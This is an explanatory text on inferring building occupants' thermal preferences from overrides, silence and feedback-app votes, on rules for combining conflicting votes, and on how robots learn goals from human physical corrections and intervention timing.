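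### What a silent room is worth

How much silence reveals about comfort depends on how often uncomfortable people act. Let c be the share of people who are comfortable, judged before anyone looks at the log, and r the reporting probability over the period in question. If comfortable people never act, Bayes' rule gives

P(comfortable | silent) = c / (c + (1 − c) × (1 − r))

The first term below the line is the comfortable people, all of them silent. The second is the uncomfortable people who are silent too.

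Take c as 0.6, which is close to the 57 percent who were satisfied or neutral in the Berkeley office survey described earlier. If uncomfortable people act with probability 0.9,

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.94

If they act with probability 0.3,

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.68

Among 100 silent people, about 6 are uncomfortable in the first case and about 32 in the second. The Ottawa bandit counts a day without an override as a win, so it would score a silent room the same in both cases. If r is 0, the answer stays at 0.6, its value before anyone looked at the log.

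An average value of r can hide a group that never acts. Suppose that 27 percent of uncomfortable people think the thermostat is broken and never touch it, as the Delaware survey suggests some do, and that all the others act with probability 0.9. The share of uncomfortable people who stay silent is then 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.343, and a silent room is comfortable with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.343) = 0.81

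Waiting longer doesn't distinguish uncomfortable people who never act from comfortable ones. If every uncomfortable person had an independent 0.3 chance of acting each week, the probability that a silent occupant is comfortable would rise from 0.68 after one week to 0.86 after four, and would approach 1 with further silence. With 27 percent of uncomfortable people never acting, it can't exceed 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.27), or about 0.85, however long the silence lasts.

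The formula also assumes that comfortable people leave the thermostat alone, but Sharma's work on routine changes suggests that they often adjust it. If they do so with probability f, the first term becomes c × (1 − f), and an untouched thermostat is weaker evidence of comfort, or no evidence if f equals r.

Estimating c and r takes a survey, such as the random prompts that Pathak and colleagues sent to people at home.

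### Using two defaults to learn a preference

Trying more than one default gives some of this information without a survey. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what an observer can infer when people's choices depend on the default. In their example, 40 percent of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out. The 40 percent who opted in acted against the default, so they presumably want to share their data, and the 35 percent who opted out presumably don't. The remaining 25 percent go along with either default, so their choices don't show what they prefer. The share of customers who prefer to share their data is therefore between 40 and 65 percent.

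In the dormitory experiment, 64 percent of abrupt rooms stayed at −3, which is an upper bound on the share of rooms whose residents preferred −3 to the alternatives. The lower bound would be the share of control rooms that students turned all the way down to −3 on their own initiative.

The method needs random assignment, which Delaware approximated. It also assumes that no one rejects an option because it is the default. The suspicious participants in the study by Ostrovksy and colleagues are a reason to doubt that, since some people may reject a default if they feel that someone is trying to steer them. Finally, the method assumes that anyone who would choose the same option under either default really prefers it. This fails for people who make the same mistake under both, for example by turning the thermostat all the way down because they believe this cools the room faster. Students who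 think the thermostat is broken don't violate this assumption, because they stay at whatever default staff set and so count among the people whose choices don't reveal their preferences.

### The case that the silent students were content

Nelson-Poteet finds that students' reactions to the experiment were neutral to slightly positive on average, with 47 percent of respondents neutral, 34 percent positive and 19 percent negative. More than half thought the possible energy savings outweighed the possible discomfort. Only half of the respondents whose rooms had been on a schedule believed they had been, compared with about a third of the control group, so many students probably never noticed the schedule.

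Occupants had little to notice, because the abrupt rooms were on average only a little over half a degree Fahrenheit cooler than the control rooms, although the settings differed by more than a degree. Some people may have had a preference too weak to be worth a walk across the room. Egebark and Ekström (2013), in *Can Indifference Make the World Greener?*, similarly found that about a third of all printing at a Swedish university followed the printers' default, whether one-sided or two-sided. If people don't object because they are indifferent, a controller that chooses the cheaper setting does little harm.

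In the abandoned pilot, students in the same halls complained in large numbers when the temperature bothered them enough, so the lack of a similar outcry in the autumn is also some evidence that few students were very uncomfortable.

The averages don't show that 29 percent of respondents whose rooms had been on a schedule said the experiment had affected them negatively. Sixteen percent of the control group said the same, even though staff had reset their rooms only once, so some of the blame was misplaced. Still, the rate was nearly twice as high among students whose defaults had changed.

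Nelson-Poteet also asked whether students would accept money to have their room in the study again. About two-thirds would not do it for $5, and 31 percent would not for $25. In a supplementary trial in February 2025, staff moved the setpoints further apart, to 69°F and 75°F, which cut the energy use of the rooms' heating and cooling units by 28 percent. Adding a weekly reset brought the reduction to 36 percent. Over a semester, that would save the university about $475 across all 566 rooms, or 84 cents a room.

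The comparison is loose because the university pays less than market price for energy, the treated rooms were more than a degree cooler before the February trial began, and students can name a high price when no money is at stake. Even so, people who never touched a thermostat may care about the temperature far more than you would guess from the log.

Nelson-Poteet concludes that the effect on students' welfare is unclear, because the default worked partly by exploiting their false belief that the thermostats were broken. The thesis suggests making sure that residents know how to use the thermostat before any future experiment, but it also warns building managers that teaching people to do so could backfire by removing the ignorance that kept many of them at the energy-saving default. A manager who follows that warning will save some energy but will still find it hard to interpret the absence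 of overrides and complaints.

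## Feedback apps and the shared office thermostat

Most office workers share a zone with other people, so a controller that follows overrides reflects the wishes of whoever adjusts the thermostat. Since about 2010, researchers and companies have tried to collect more people's wishes by letting everyone in a zone vote from a phone, a web page or a button on the wall. Voting takes less effort than phoning a dispatcher, and nobody has to change a shared thermostat in front of colleagues. But the controller still needs a rule for interpreting silence, and it also needs one for handling conflicting votes.

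### Three ways to vote

The University of California, Davis, launched TherMOOstat in September 2014 as a widget on its web portal and added a phone version in October 2015. Users enter their building and room and rate how it feels there as Hot, Warm, Perfect, Chilly or Cold. The votes go to the university's energy office. Before TherMOOstat, most students couldn't file a repair request through the university's online system, according to *Occupant thermal feedback for improved efficiency in university buildings* (Pritoni, Salmon and colleagues, 2017).

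Comfy, an app from Building Robotics, acts on each request at once. Pressing "Warm My Space" or "Cool My Space" delivers a burst of warm or cool air for about ten minutes, and a third button, "I Am Comfy", records that the temperature is acceptable. In *Control for the People*, Baker and Hoyt analysed requests from 16 office sites in the United States and India. Both worked for Building Robotics, which had an interest in the results.

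In *Occupants’ Interaction With an Occupant Voting System*, Khan, Kolarik and Weitzmann (2021) studied TiAQ, a panel with buttons for Too Cold, Too Warm, Draught, Stuffy and Fine. They ran trials of up to seven months in two Danish office buildings and at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with most of the panels mounted near office entrances.

### Who voted, and for how long

TherMOOstat had about 4,300 users in 2015, who voted roughly twice each. Students made up 89 percent of widget users, while staff made up 57 percent of those using the phone version, so the energy office would have learned little about staff without the phone version. The votes covered 152 of the 498 buildings on the list, and most came from buildings with heavy student traffic.

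Pritoni and colleagues give the total for 2015 as just under 10,000 votes in one passage and more than 10,000 in others. Both figures look too high. The paper's monthly averages add up to only about 7,300. Sanguinetti, Pritoni and colleagues (2017), in *Upscaling participatory thermal sensing*, report 12,000 votes over the first 23 months, with about 900 a month in the first two months. If 10,000 of those votes came in 2015, almost none would be left for the first half of 2016.

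Participation fell after those first two months and dropped sharply in summer. The phone version brought a recovery, mainly among staff, but student votes still trended downward after Sanguinetti and colleagues adjusted for enrolment. In a survey of 46 users, 89 percent expected voting to make their space more comfortable, and 20 percent expected a change within minutes. But someone at the energy office had to read each vote and decide whether to act, and one user complained of "ZERO response to my feedback". Sanguinetti and colleagues also suggest that the novelty wore off, or that repairs left people with less to report. Any of these could explain the decline, so fewer votes do not necessarily mean that people were more comfortable.

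Khan and colleagues found the same decline in the longer Danish trial, which covered office space used by about 110 people. The share of questionnaire respondents who said they voted daily fell from 25 percent at the start to about 6 percent by the end. About one in ten said they never voted, but only 27 to 47 percent of occupants answered most of the questionnaires, so the true share of people who never voted may be higher. Among the earlier studies that Khan and colleagues compared, those shorter than 30 days collected more than three votes per person per day, and those longer than 100 days collected fewer than 0.1.

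People also voted more often when voting was more convenient. In two short trials, when the researchers went from one panel to seven, votes per person per day rose from 0.93 to 1.47 in one building and from 0.76 to 1.0 in the other.

Use of Comfy looks steadier, settling only slightly below its level in the first few months. Among its users, 20 percent made requests at least weekly, 40 percent in two or three weeks of each month, and 40 percent at least monthly. These shares add up to 100 percent, so they evidently exclude people who never opened the app or had stopped using it. Comfy also gives users a quick benefit, because the air changes within minutes.

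### Whether uncomfortable people voted more

TherMOOstat users tended to vote when they were uncomfortable, so their votes can't be treated as a poll of the whole campus. Of the votes up to December 2015, 34 percent were Cold, 21 percent Chilly, 18 percent Perfect, 10 percent Warm and 17 percent Hot, which means 82 percent reported discomfort. In the user survey, 98 percent of respondents said they voted when they were uncomfortable, 13 percent when they were comfortable and 16 percent when they were bored.

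The Danish trial allows a rough estimate of the size of the difference. About 80 percent of questionnaire respondents were satisfied with the temperature, but only about 60 percent of the votes on temperature were Fine. If f is the share of people who are satisfied and v the share of votes that are Fine, then

votes per dissatisfied person / votes per satisfied person = f × (1 − v) / (v × (1 − f))

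which is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.2), or about 2.7. Khan and colleagues put the gap down to other things as well, including the different wording of the two questions, so 2.7 is only a guide.

*Field investigations of a smiley-face polling station for recording occupant satisfaction* (Lassen, Goia and colleagues, 2020) compared votes at stations in two office buildings with 473 survey answers collected in ten rounds. Complaints at the stations correlated closely with complaints in the surveys, including when the researchers deliberately changed the temperature. But the bias from people who didn't vote was large and variable, so the stations could measure occupants' overall satisfaction inaccurately. Votes therefore seem better for detecting that a room has become colder than for measuring how many people are dissatisfied.

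Even a trend in the votes can mislead, because comfortable people may stop voting faster than uncomfortable ones. Over the long TiAQ trials, the number of Fine votes fell significantly, while votes for Draught and Stuffy showed no clear trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 people are comfortable and 20 are not, and that at first half of each group votes every day, so 80 percent of the votes are Fine. Six months later, everyone is as comfortable as before, but only a tenth of the comfortable people and three-tenths of the others still vote. That gives eight Fine votes and six complaints, so the share of Fine votes has fallen to 57 percent.

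Some people also voted many times in a row. Khan and colleagues counted presses on the same panel no more than a second apart as repeats, which made up between 27 and 60 percent of the votes, depending on the trial. They interpreted one run of 24 presses on Too Warm and Stuffy as strong feeling, and one of 26 presses across all the buttons as mischief. The panels kept voters anonymous, so one person who waited a minute between presses would have looked like several people. The panels also could not have identified proxy votes, and one occupant did ask a colleague to cast a particular vote for them.

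### What happened to the votes

TherMOOstat's staff mostly used the votes to look for equipment faults. Three people, together working the equivalent of one full-time job on the project, compared each vote with the building management system's records of temperature, airflow and setpoints. About a dozen times they found a stuck valve or damper. One occupant sent 25 cold votes in a month because of a broken part on a heating coil. A controller that counted votes would have given that person 25 times as much influence as a colleague who voted once.

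Disagreements sometimes had physical causes too. When occupants reported that one room was warm and the room next to it was cold, staff found that a closed vent in the warm room was pushing extra air into the rooms around it. They adjusted the vents, and occupants of both rooms were pleased. In another zone, where occupants kept sending conflicting votes, staff explained to each of them where the zone's boundaries were, what the others were experiencing and how to adapt to the temperature. This was considerate, but explanations alone do not change the setpoint.

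The votes also suggested that the university was cooling too much in summer and heating too much in winter across campus. Cold votes made up a larger share in warmer quarters of the year, and hot votes a larger share in cooler ones. Correcting the overcooling and overheating would please most voters and save energy.

Pritoni and colleagues also built a prototype that acted on votes without staff. In January 2016, they compared three strategies in a small office building with three zones, running each for a full day at a time. The first followed the campus schedule. The second averaged the votes every five minutes, on a scale from +2 for the coldest answer to −2 for Hot, and added the result to the setpoint in °F for two hours. (The paper assigns +2 to Chilly and +1 to Cold, probably by mistake.) The third did the same, but after two hours without a vote it let the setpoint drift towards the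 outdoor temperature by half a degree an hour, down to a minimum of 62°F (17°C) in business hours. It also saved energy when sensors detected nobody.

Averaging the votes does not account for how many people voted. If one person in a room of ten votes cold and nobody else votes, the setpoint rises as much as if all ten had voted cold. The nine who are content affect the setpoint only if they press Perfect.

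The drifting strategy cut gas use by more than 30 percent after adjustment for the weather, and Pritoni and colleagues conclude that it did not compromise comfort. Their evidence for this is two or three votes a day, which averaged "chilly" under the ordinary schedule and "cold" under the drifting one. If the votes show anything, they show a slight loss of comfort. The researchers acknowledge that the software can't tell a comfortable room from an empty one or from one where people are unable to vote, and they compare an absence of votes to a broken "human sensor".

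Comfy settles immediate conflicts in favour of the latest request. If someone asks for cool air while warm air is flowing, the warm air stops. Baker and Hoyt call such conflicts uncommon, though a person who can see that a colleague has just asked for heat may not want to cancel it. Over time, the software learns a range of setpoints for each zone and time of day. Requests narrow the range, and a lack of requests lets it widen, which the company calls "Green Time". A wider range makes sense for a conference room that is empty every morning. However, Baker and Hoyt describe the range as depending on the number of requests, so it could also widen in an occupied zone where people are reluctant to make them. They say that without engagement Comfy would gradually condition every zone less, at some risk to comfort.

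The requests show how much people differ. On average, requests for warmth came at 71.3°F (21.8°C) and requests for cooling at 74°F (23.3°C). But almost one user in ten typically asked for warmth above 74°F, and one in ten for cooling below 69°F (20.6°C). Sunlight, a badly placed thermostat or a wish for fresh air may explain some of these unusual requests. In conference rooms, requests for cooling far outnumbered requests for warmth, and Baker and Hoyt suspect that people in long meetings wanted ventilation.

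Votes in TiAQ did not control anything, but 10 of the 40 people who answered a question about their expectations thought the votes would guide the heating or a retrofit. At the end, 18 respondents asked for some response to their feedback.

### A setpoint fitted to 19 months of dissatisfaction

Lin and Kokogiannakis (2020), in *Development of a Bayesian based adaptive optimisation algorithm for the thermostat settings*, used feedback only from dissatisfied occupants. They put small devices at 21 places in a Sydney office of the engineering firm Arup, which had about 375 workstations, and collected data for about 19 months. Each device measured the conditions around it and had buttons for "Want Warmer" and "Want Cooler", but no button for occupants who were content. The researchers sent no reminders and note that some occupants didn't know the buttons existed.

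With two buttons, their model reduces to a logistic curve of the form Gunay used, with fitted numbers a and b. Here the curve gives the chance that a press at a given temperature is a request for cooling. The best setpoint is −a/b, the temperature at which the two requests are equally likely. The researchers estimated a and b by Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as data arrive. In the adaptive version, every new press shifted the recommended setpoint a little.

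The best single temperature was 23.5°C, compared with the office's target of about 23°C. By the researchers' measure, switching to it would reduce dissatisfaction by only 0.25 percent. Updating the setpoint after every press would reduce it by 1.47 percent, and doing so separately for each zone would reduce it by 1.20 to 5.19 percent. The researchers calculated these figures from the recorded presses, using a modified version of Fanger's comfort model, and nobody tried the new setpoints in the office. The figures cover only people who pressed a button.

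The two zones with enough data to analyse had fewer than 500 requests for more or less heat, or about one per working day. In both zones, the adaptive setpoint at some point reached 28°C, the highest value allowed. A controller that followed it would have made a Sydney office very warm because of requests from a few people.

Like Federspiel's crossing point for complaints, this method handles rare temperatures well, but not unequal willingness to report. If cold people are k times as likely to press as equally uncomfortable warm people, the recommended setpoint rises by ln(k)/b. With hypothetical values of 0.5 per °C for b and 2 for k, it rises by 1.4°C, far more than the half-degree change that the Sydney data supported. The distortion is largest when b is small, which means people request warmth and cooling at similar temperatures.

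### Who is in the room

Only people in a room can press a button on its wall, but an app also lets them vote from memory after they leave. Sanguinetti and colleagues have considered asking users whether they are still in the room.

If two people are equally likely to vote on a day they are in the office, but one comes in five days a week and the other only one, the first will cast about five times as many votes. That is reasonable if the aim is to serve whoever is present at any given time. It is less reasonable if the second person stays home because the office is too cold, and the only way to find that out is to ask.

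Occupancy also determines when the equipment runs. A shared zone's hours run from the earliest arrival to the latest departure, so grouping several rooms into one zone reduces what occupancy-based control can save. The ASHRAE Journal treats this as an argument for smaller units serving smaller zones. Someone who comes in at six is also the only person voting until someone else arrives. If the controller learns a setpoint for each hour, the early-morning setpoints will closely match that person's preferences, and anyone who later starts coming in early will inherit them.

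In large rooms, detecting presence can save energy without any rule about preferences. Students' votes that they were cold led the Davis team to a 296-seat lecture hall where the fan ran 17 hours a day, including weekends, and the setpoint was 72°F all year. The team used an existing carbon dioxide sensor to run the fan only when the room was occupied, and widened the gap between the heating and cooling setpoints. Weather-adjusted heating energy fell by 23 percent.

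A controller could also change the setpoint as people come and go. Martinez-Alcaraz, de la Barra and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Building Controls Based on Individual Thermal Preferences*, simulated an Amsterdam office with three occupants: one who liked it cool, one who liked it warm and one in between. They drew these types from 4,065 survey responses in a public database. Each occupant was present for a little under half of working hours. They scored comfort by dividing the chance that a person would want no change by the highest chance that any temperature could give that person. A single compromise setpoint scored 76 percent on average, while one that adjusted to whoever was present scored 82 percent and used about 2 percent more energy.

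Six points is a modest gain. The simulation also started with each type of person's preferences, which a real building has to learn. The preference model predicted the right answer only 65 percent of the time.

### Ten preferences and one setpoint

When everyone is present, the controller needs a rule for combining their preferences. For example, ten people in one zone might prefer 21, 21.5, 22, 22, 22.5, 22.5, 23, 23, 24.5 and 24.5°C, with anyone counted as dissatisfied if the zone is more than 1°C from their preferred temperature.

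The mean is 22.65°C, which leaves four people dissatisfied. More extreme wishes move the mean further, so a person can gain by exaggerating. If one of the two warmest asks for 28°C instead of 24.5°C, the mean rises by 0.35°C. The median, the middle value when the wishes are in order, is 22.5°C and leaves three people dissatisfied. It wouldn't change if that person asked for 28°C, so it is better suited to an office where people overstate what they want. Tekler and colleagues cite a controller that minimised the sum of the differences between each person's preferred temperature and the actual one. If these are absolute differences, that is the median rule.

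Choosing the setpoint that dissatisfies the fewest people gives 22°C, which dissatisfies only the two who want 24.5°C. Tekler and colleagues used a similar rule in their simulation of an office in Singapore. They chose the temperature that suited the most people and broke ties by taking the highest, which saves cooling energy. The rule gets closest to the industry's 80 percent target. But it would leave the same two people 2.5°C from their preferred temperature every day, and it would give their discomfort no more weight if they wanted 30°C.

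Taking turns spreads the discomfort. The zone could run at 22°C four days a week and at 23.5°C on the fifth. The two people who like it warmest would be comfortable one day in five, and the average number of dissatisfied people would rise from 2 to 2.4 a day, because four others would be too warm on the fifth day. Large buildings respond too slowly for turns much shorter than a day, and people would need to know the schedule so they could dress for it.

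Calculation alone can't settle which of these rules is fair, since they differ over whether to count people, degrees or turns. Whoever writes the software decides, often without saying so. *Current trends and future directions for addressing multi-domain occupant demands* (Martinez-Alcaraz, de la Barra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of controls that manage at least two kinds of comfort, such as temperature and light. Controllers that optimise or learn often relied on fixed weights, which made the trade-offs hard to interpret. Only 14 of the studies involved real occupants, most of them alone in an office, so there is little evidence on how people who share a room react to any rule.

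A rule that looks neutral can still disadvantage one group. Khan and colleagues cite a study of 402 workstations in 20 commercial buildings, in which women's and men's satisfaction with the temperature differed significantly because they wore different amounts of clothing. In an overcooled office where women dress more lightly than men, the pair who want 24.5°C are likely to be women, and the fewest-dissatisfied rule would overrule them every day. Comfy collects no information on age or gender, and TiAQ's panels can't identify anyone. This protects occupants' privacy but prevents anyone from checking whether one group's votes count for less.

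### When two of the ten do most of the reporting

So far, the controller has known all ten wishes. Suppose instead that it knows only the requests people send, that the two warmest people each send one with probability 0.8 on a given day, and that the other eight do so with probability 0.1. Over many days, the average request is

(0.8 × 49 + 0.1 × 177.5) / (0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 8) = 56.95 / 2.4 = 23.7°C

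where 49 is the sum of the two warmest wishes and 177.5 the sum of the other eight. The rules react differently to this bias:

| Rule | Setpoint if all ten count | Dissatisfied | Setpoint from requests | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.65°C | 4 | 23.7°C | 6 |
| Median | 22.5°C | 3 | 24.5°C | 8 |
| Fewest dissatisfied | 22°C | 2 | 23.5°C | 4 |

The median does worst. It resists exaggeration by one person, but the two warmest people send two-thirds of the requests, so the median is one of theirs.

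Inverse probability weighting corrects for this. The controller divides each request by the sender's reporting probability r, so that a request from someone who rarely reports also stands in for the days when that person said nothing:

estimated mean = sum of (request / r) / sum of (1 / r)

A request from one of the warmest pair gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a request from anyone else gets a weight of 10. On average, each person then contributes a weight of 1 per day, and the estimate settles at 226.5/10, or 22.65°C.

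The reweighted estimate takes time to settle. On about 41 percent of days, the only requests come from the warm pair, and the estimate is 24.5°C whatever the weights. If both of them report along with the person who wants 21°C, the estimate is 21.7°C. If the third person wants 23°C instead, it is 23.3°C. If a controller reweighted each day's requests separately, its estimate would swing by more than a degree from day to day depending on who reported. Pooling 20 working days would reduce the typical error to about 0.2°C, provided everyone decided afresh each day whether to report.

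Wrong reporting probabilities bias the corrected estimate. If the controller used a probability of 0.2 for the eight quieter people when the true figure was 0.1, the estimate would settle at about 23°C. The method also fails for anyone who never reports, because there is no request to weight. If the people who want 21°C and 21.5°C never report, the estimate settles at 23°C, the mean of the other eight, and more data will only reduce the uncertainty around that wrong value.

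The warm pair have more reason to report than the others, because at 22°C they are 2.5°C from their preferred temperature and nobody else is more than 1°C from theirs. The raw requests may therefore partly measure discomfort, which arguably ought to count. But a frequent reporter may also be someone who finds the app easy to use or has seen it work. If strength of feeling should count, asking people how strongly they feel is a better way to measure it. Because discomfort affects reporting, reporting probabilities also depend on the setpoint. At 24.5°C the pair would stop reporting and the others would start, so the controller would have to estimate the probabilities again after any large change.

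### Estimating how readily people report

Random prompts, like those Pathak and colleagues sent to people at home, can be used to estimate a reporting probability directly, but this takes many questions. Suppose someone answers 20 prompts, is uncomfortable in four of them and had sent a request in one of those four. The best estimate is 0.25, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.01 to 0.8, and the weight, its inverse, anywhere from just over 1 to more than 100. An operator would do better to pool data from people who behave alike, or to cap the weights and accept some bias.

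Short surveys of a whole floor, like the ten rounds that Lassen and colleagues ran, need fewer answers from each person and give a probability for the group. One survey at the start of a project isn't enough, because those researchers found that the bias varied.

*A smart and less intrusive feedback request algorithm towards human-centered HVAC operation* treats volunteering feedback as a behaviour in its own right and learns a person's preferences from both volunteered and requested responses. It also describes a procedure for deciding when a question is worth the interruption. Questions chosen this way can teach a model about preferences efficiently, but an operator who wants to know how often people stay silent while uncomfortable also needs to send some questions at random, or at least with known probabilities.

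Researchers can sometimes estimate how readily people report problems without surveying them. New York City's 311 service receives over three million reports a year of problems such as fallen branches. The counts alone can't distinguish a neighbourhood with few problems from one where few people report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) solves this with repeat reports. The first report of a fallen branch shows that the branch exists, and the rate of further reports while it remains there shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report problems like it.

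Their model assumes that people report an existing problem independently and at a steady average rate λ, a pattern known as a Poisson process. For each incident, the researchers start counting just after the first report and stop when the city inspects or repairs it, or after a fixed limit, such as 100 days. They then estimate

λ = total number of further reports / total time observed

The first report has to be left out of the count because every incident in the data has one, however slowly people report. The count also can't stop just before the second report, because the number of further reports would then always be zero. The average delay between a problem's appearance and its first report is 1/λ, where λ is the reporting rate. In an invented example, three fallen branches lie for 10, 20 and 30 days after the first report and receive six further reports in total. λ is then 6/60, or 0.1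 reports a day, and the average delay is ten days.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to reports about street trees in New York and to more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. In New York they filtered out repeat reports by the same caller and accounted for the type of problem and the tree's condition. For a dangerous, average-sized tree, the estimated reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens, and some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others. Reporting rates in New York were higher where more residents were white, had degrees or had high incomes, but some of these patterns differed in Chicago. The researchers also checked their estimates against storms, for which they knew roughly when the damage happened. The number of incidents per tree had a slight negative relationship with the estimated reporting rate, so simple counts would have misled the city.

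The method suits building faults that many people run into. At Davis, 31 people sent 43 responses about a large basement classroom over 79 days, after staff had wrongly reprogrammed the boxes that supplied its air. Counting each person once and leaving out the first report gives 30 reports in 79 days, or 0.38 a day. If the fault lasted throughout, the average delay before a first report would be about 2.6 days, and the chance of at least one report on a given day would be 1 − e^−0.38, or about 32 percent. With similar figures for other rooms, an operator could work out how strongly a week without reports suggests that the air in each room is fine.

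The method suits preferences much less well. Liu and colleagues warn that it works for public problems that separate people come across, but doesn't easily handle private ones such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people who might report them talk to each other. People who share an office also talk, and once one of them has voted, the others may not. The method also estimates a reporting rate for each place and type of problem, whereas the weighting in the ten-person example needs a rate for each person. Nine colleagues can't confirm one person's wish for 24.5°C as they could confirm a fault, so an operator still has to ask the quiet members of a zone what they want.

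## Learning from the corrections people give robots

People who work beside a robot can correct it by taking hold of it and moving it. Like a thermostat override, a correction replaces the machine's action with another, and researchers use it as evidence of what the person wants. A correction gives more information than an override because the person shows a whole movement instead of choosing one number. But as with overrides, people differ in how readily they step in, and most of the record consists of moments when nobody did.

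### A push as a choice

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a person's push on a robot arm as information about the task. Robot arms usually treat a push as a disturbance, yielding while the person pushes and then returning to their planned path. In the paper's example, an arm is carrying a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, and its owner pushes it down because the mug would break if it slipped from that height. An ordinary arm rises again when the owner lets go, so the owner has to keep pushing, while an arm that learns from the push keeps the mug low for the rest of the trip.

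Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the person has a reward in mind, which the robot's program has to estimate:

reward = θ · φ − λ × (the person's force)²

Here φ is a list of measurable features, such as the mug's height and tilt, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. Only the person knows the weights. The last term, where λ is a positive constant, penalizes human effort to discourage the robot from relying on people to steer it.

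The model allows for clumsy pushes. It assumes only that people are more likely to make a push the more reward it leads to. The program bends the planned path in the direction of the push, takes the result as the path the person wants, and updates the weights:

new θ = old θ + α × (features of the person's path − features of the planned path)

where α is a step size. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weight on height starts at 0, α is 0.1, and the height of the mug adds up to 20 along the planned path and 15 along the person's. The new weight is 0.1 × (15 − 20) = −0.5, so the program will now choose lower paths.

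In a user study with a seven-jointed arm, participants corrected the angle of a cup, the arm's distance from a table and its path near a laptop. In all three tasks, they spent less effort and less time pushing when the arm learned from their corrections. The researchers chose the goals and showed them to the participants, because they had no direct access to people's private preferences. The study therefore shows that a push can convey a goal someone has been shown, which is easier than discovering what someone privately wants.

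Someone who presses the mug down may also tilt it by accident, and the update rule would treat the tilt as deliberate. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning and address it by updating only the feature that best matches the correction. They also point out that an advantage of learning weights instead of a path is that an arm pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next.

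Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the idea to many other things people do around robots. In their account, a person picks an option c from a set of options, each of which leads to some behaviour by the robot with reward r:

P(person picks c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is 0, the person is equally likely to pick any option, so we learn nothing from their choice. A person who can switch a robot off chooses between pressing the button and letting the robot do what it was about to do. With two options, the formula reduces to a logistic curve like those Gunay fitted to thermostat overrides, except that the input is the difference in reward between the options instead of the temperature.

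The researcher usually has to guess which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. For example, if someone turns the office thermostat that stops at 24°C up to its limit, a program that takes the limit into account will conclude that the person wants 24°C or more, while one that assumes every temperature was available will conclude that the person wants about 24°C.

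### The threshold for stepping in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene as well as the correction that follows. A person who sees a robot moving fast towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop will probably step in. If the jar is plastic, they may not bother. The decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do and on how bad the result would be:

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(person's action) − expected Q(robot's action) − c)

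Q is the value of an action, the total reward expected to follow from it. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The value of the robot's action is an expectation because the person must decide before seeing the robot's next move. The person is more likely than not to intervene when the value of their own action exceeds the expected value of the robot's by more than the threshold c.

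Korkmaz and Bıyık say that c depends on the effort of intervening, so for a thermostat it would include the walk to the controls. If the gap in value is 2, the person intervenes with a probability of 84 percent when c is 1, but only 2 percent when c is 4, perhaps because the controls are across the room. The robot's mistake and the person's preference are the same in both cases. In a shared office, c would also have to cover the awkwardness of overruling colleagues.

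Any error in c produces an equal error in the estimated gap between the person's action and the robot's. Suppose a person intervenes in 16 percent of moments of a given kind. Φ equals 16 percent at about −1, so the gap must be about c − 1. If c is 1, the robot's action is as good as the person's, and if c is 3, it is two units worse. We can't tell which is true from the timing of interventions. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task, and in their simulations they tuned it to keep the intervention rate below 30 percent. That is harmless when simulated supervisors follow the same formula, but a real person's c is unknown.

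Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the model on ten people supervising a real arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole in a box. The participants intervened about 30 to 40 percent of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a rule that always guessed "no intervention" and a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Each participant had first watched the arm make three attempts, which helped them anticipate its behaviour. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model assumes these expectations are accurate. It also considers only the current moment, although people may watch for a while before deciding.

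### What timing and content reveal

Two studies from 2026 look at that longer period, using records from the same experiment. In February, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed data from 120 people recruited from a university community. Each spent about an hour supervising a robot arm as it made 64 attempts to put shapes into holes of the matching colour, and could take hold of the gripper at any time. The researchers told participants that the arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn a bonus for successful attempts. In fact, the arm followed preplanned paths, some aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, and everyone received the full bonus. The experiment produced 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections.

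Wang and colleagues first trained a program to predict when people would step in, using seven features of the arm's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the hole. The program predicted this better than one that relied only on the efficiency of the path, which earlier studies usually used to explain corrections.

They then tested whether the timing of a correction helped to identify the hole that the person had in mind. At the start of a correction, a program can estimate this from where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they began to push. Adding the timing improved the estimate when the analysis left out corrections in the last tenth of the path, but made the estimate worse when the analysis included them. Timing didn't help once the correction had ended, because people usually let go of the gripper very close to the right hole. Timing is therefore most useful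 to a robot that has to respond while the person is still pushing.

The threshold for stepping in may also depend on how competent the robot seems. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, the researchers found that people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the arm appeared more competent. A program that treated early interventions as signs of serious mistakes would judge that arm too harshly.

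Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, then compared what a program can learn from the timing of a correction with what it can learn from the content. They used the 876 corrections that came in the first 90 percent of the planned path, which suggests that most of the original 3,585 came in the last tenth.

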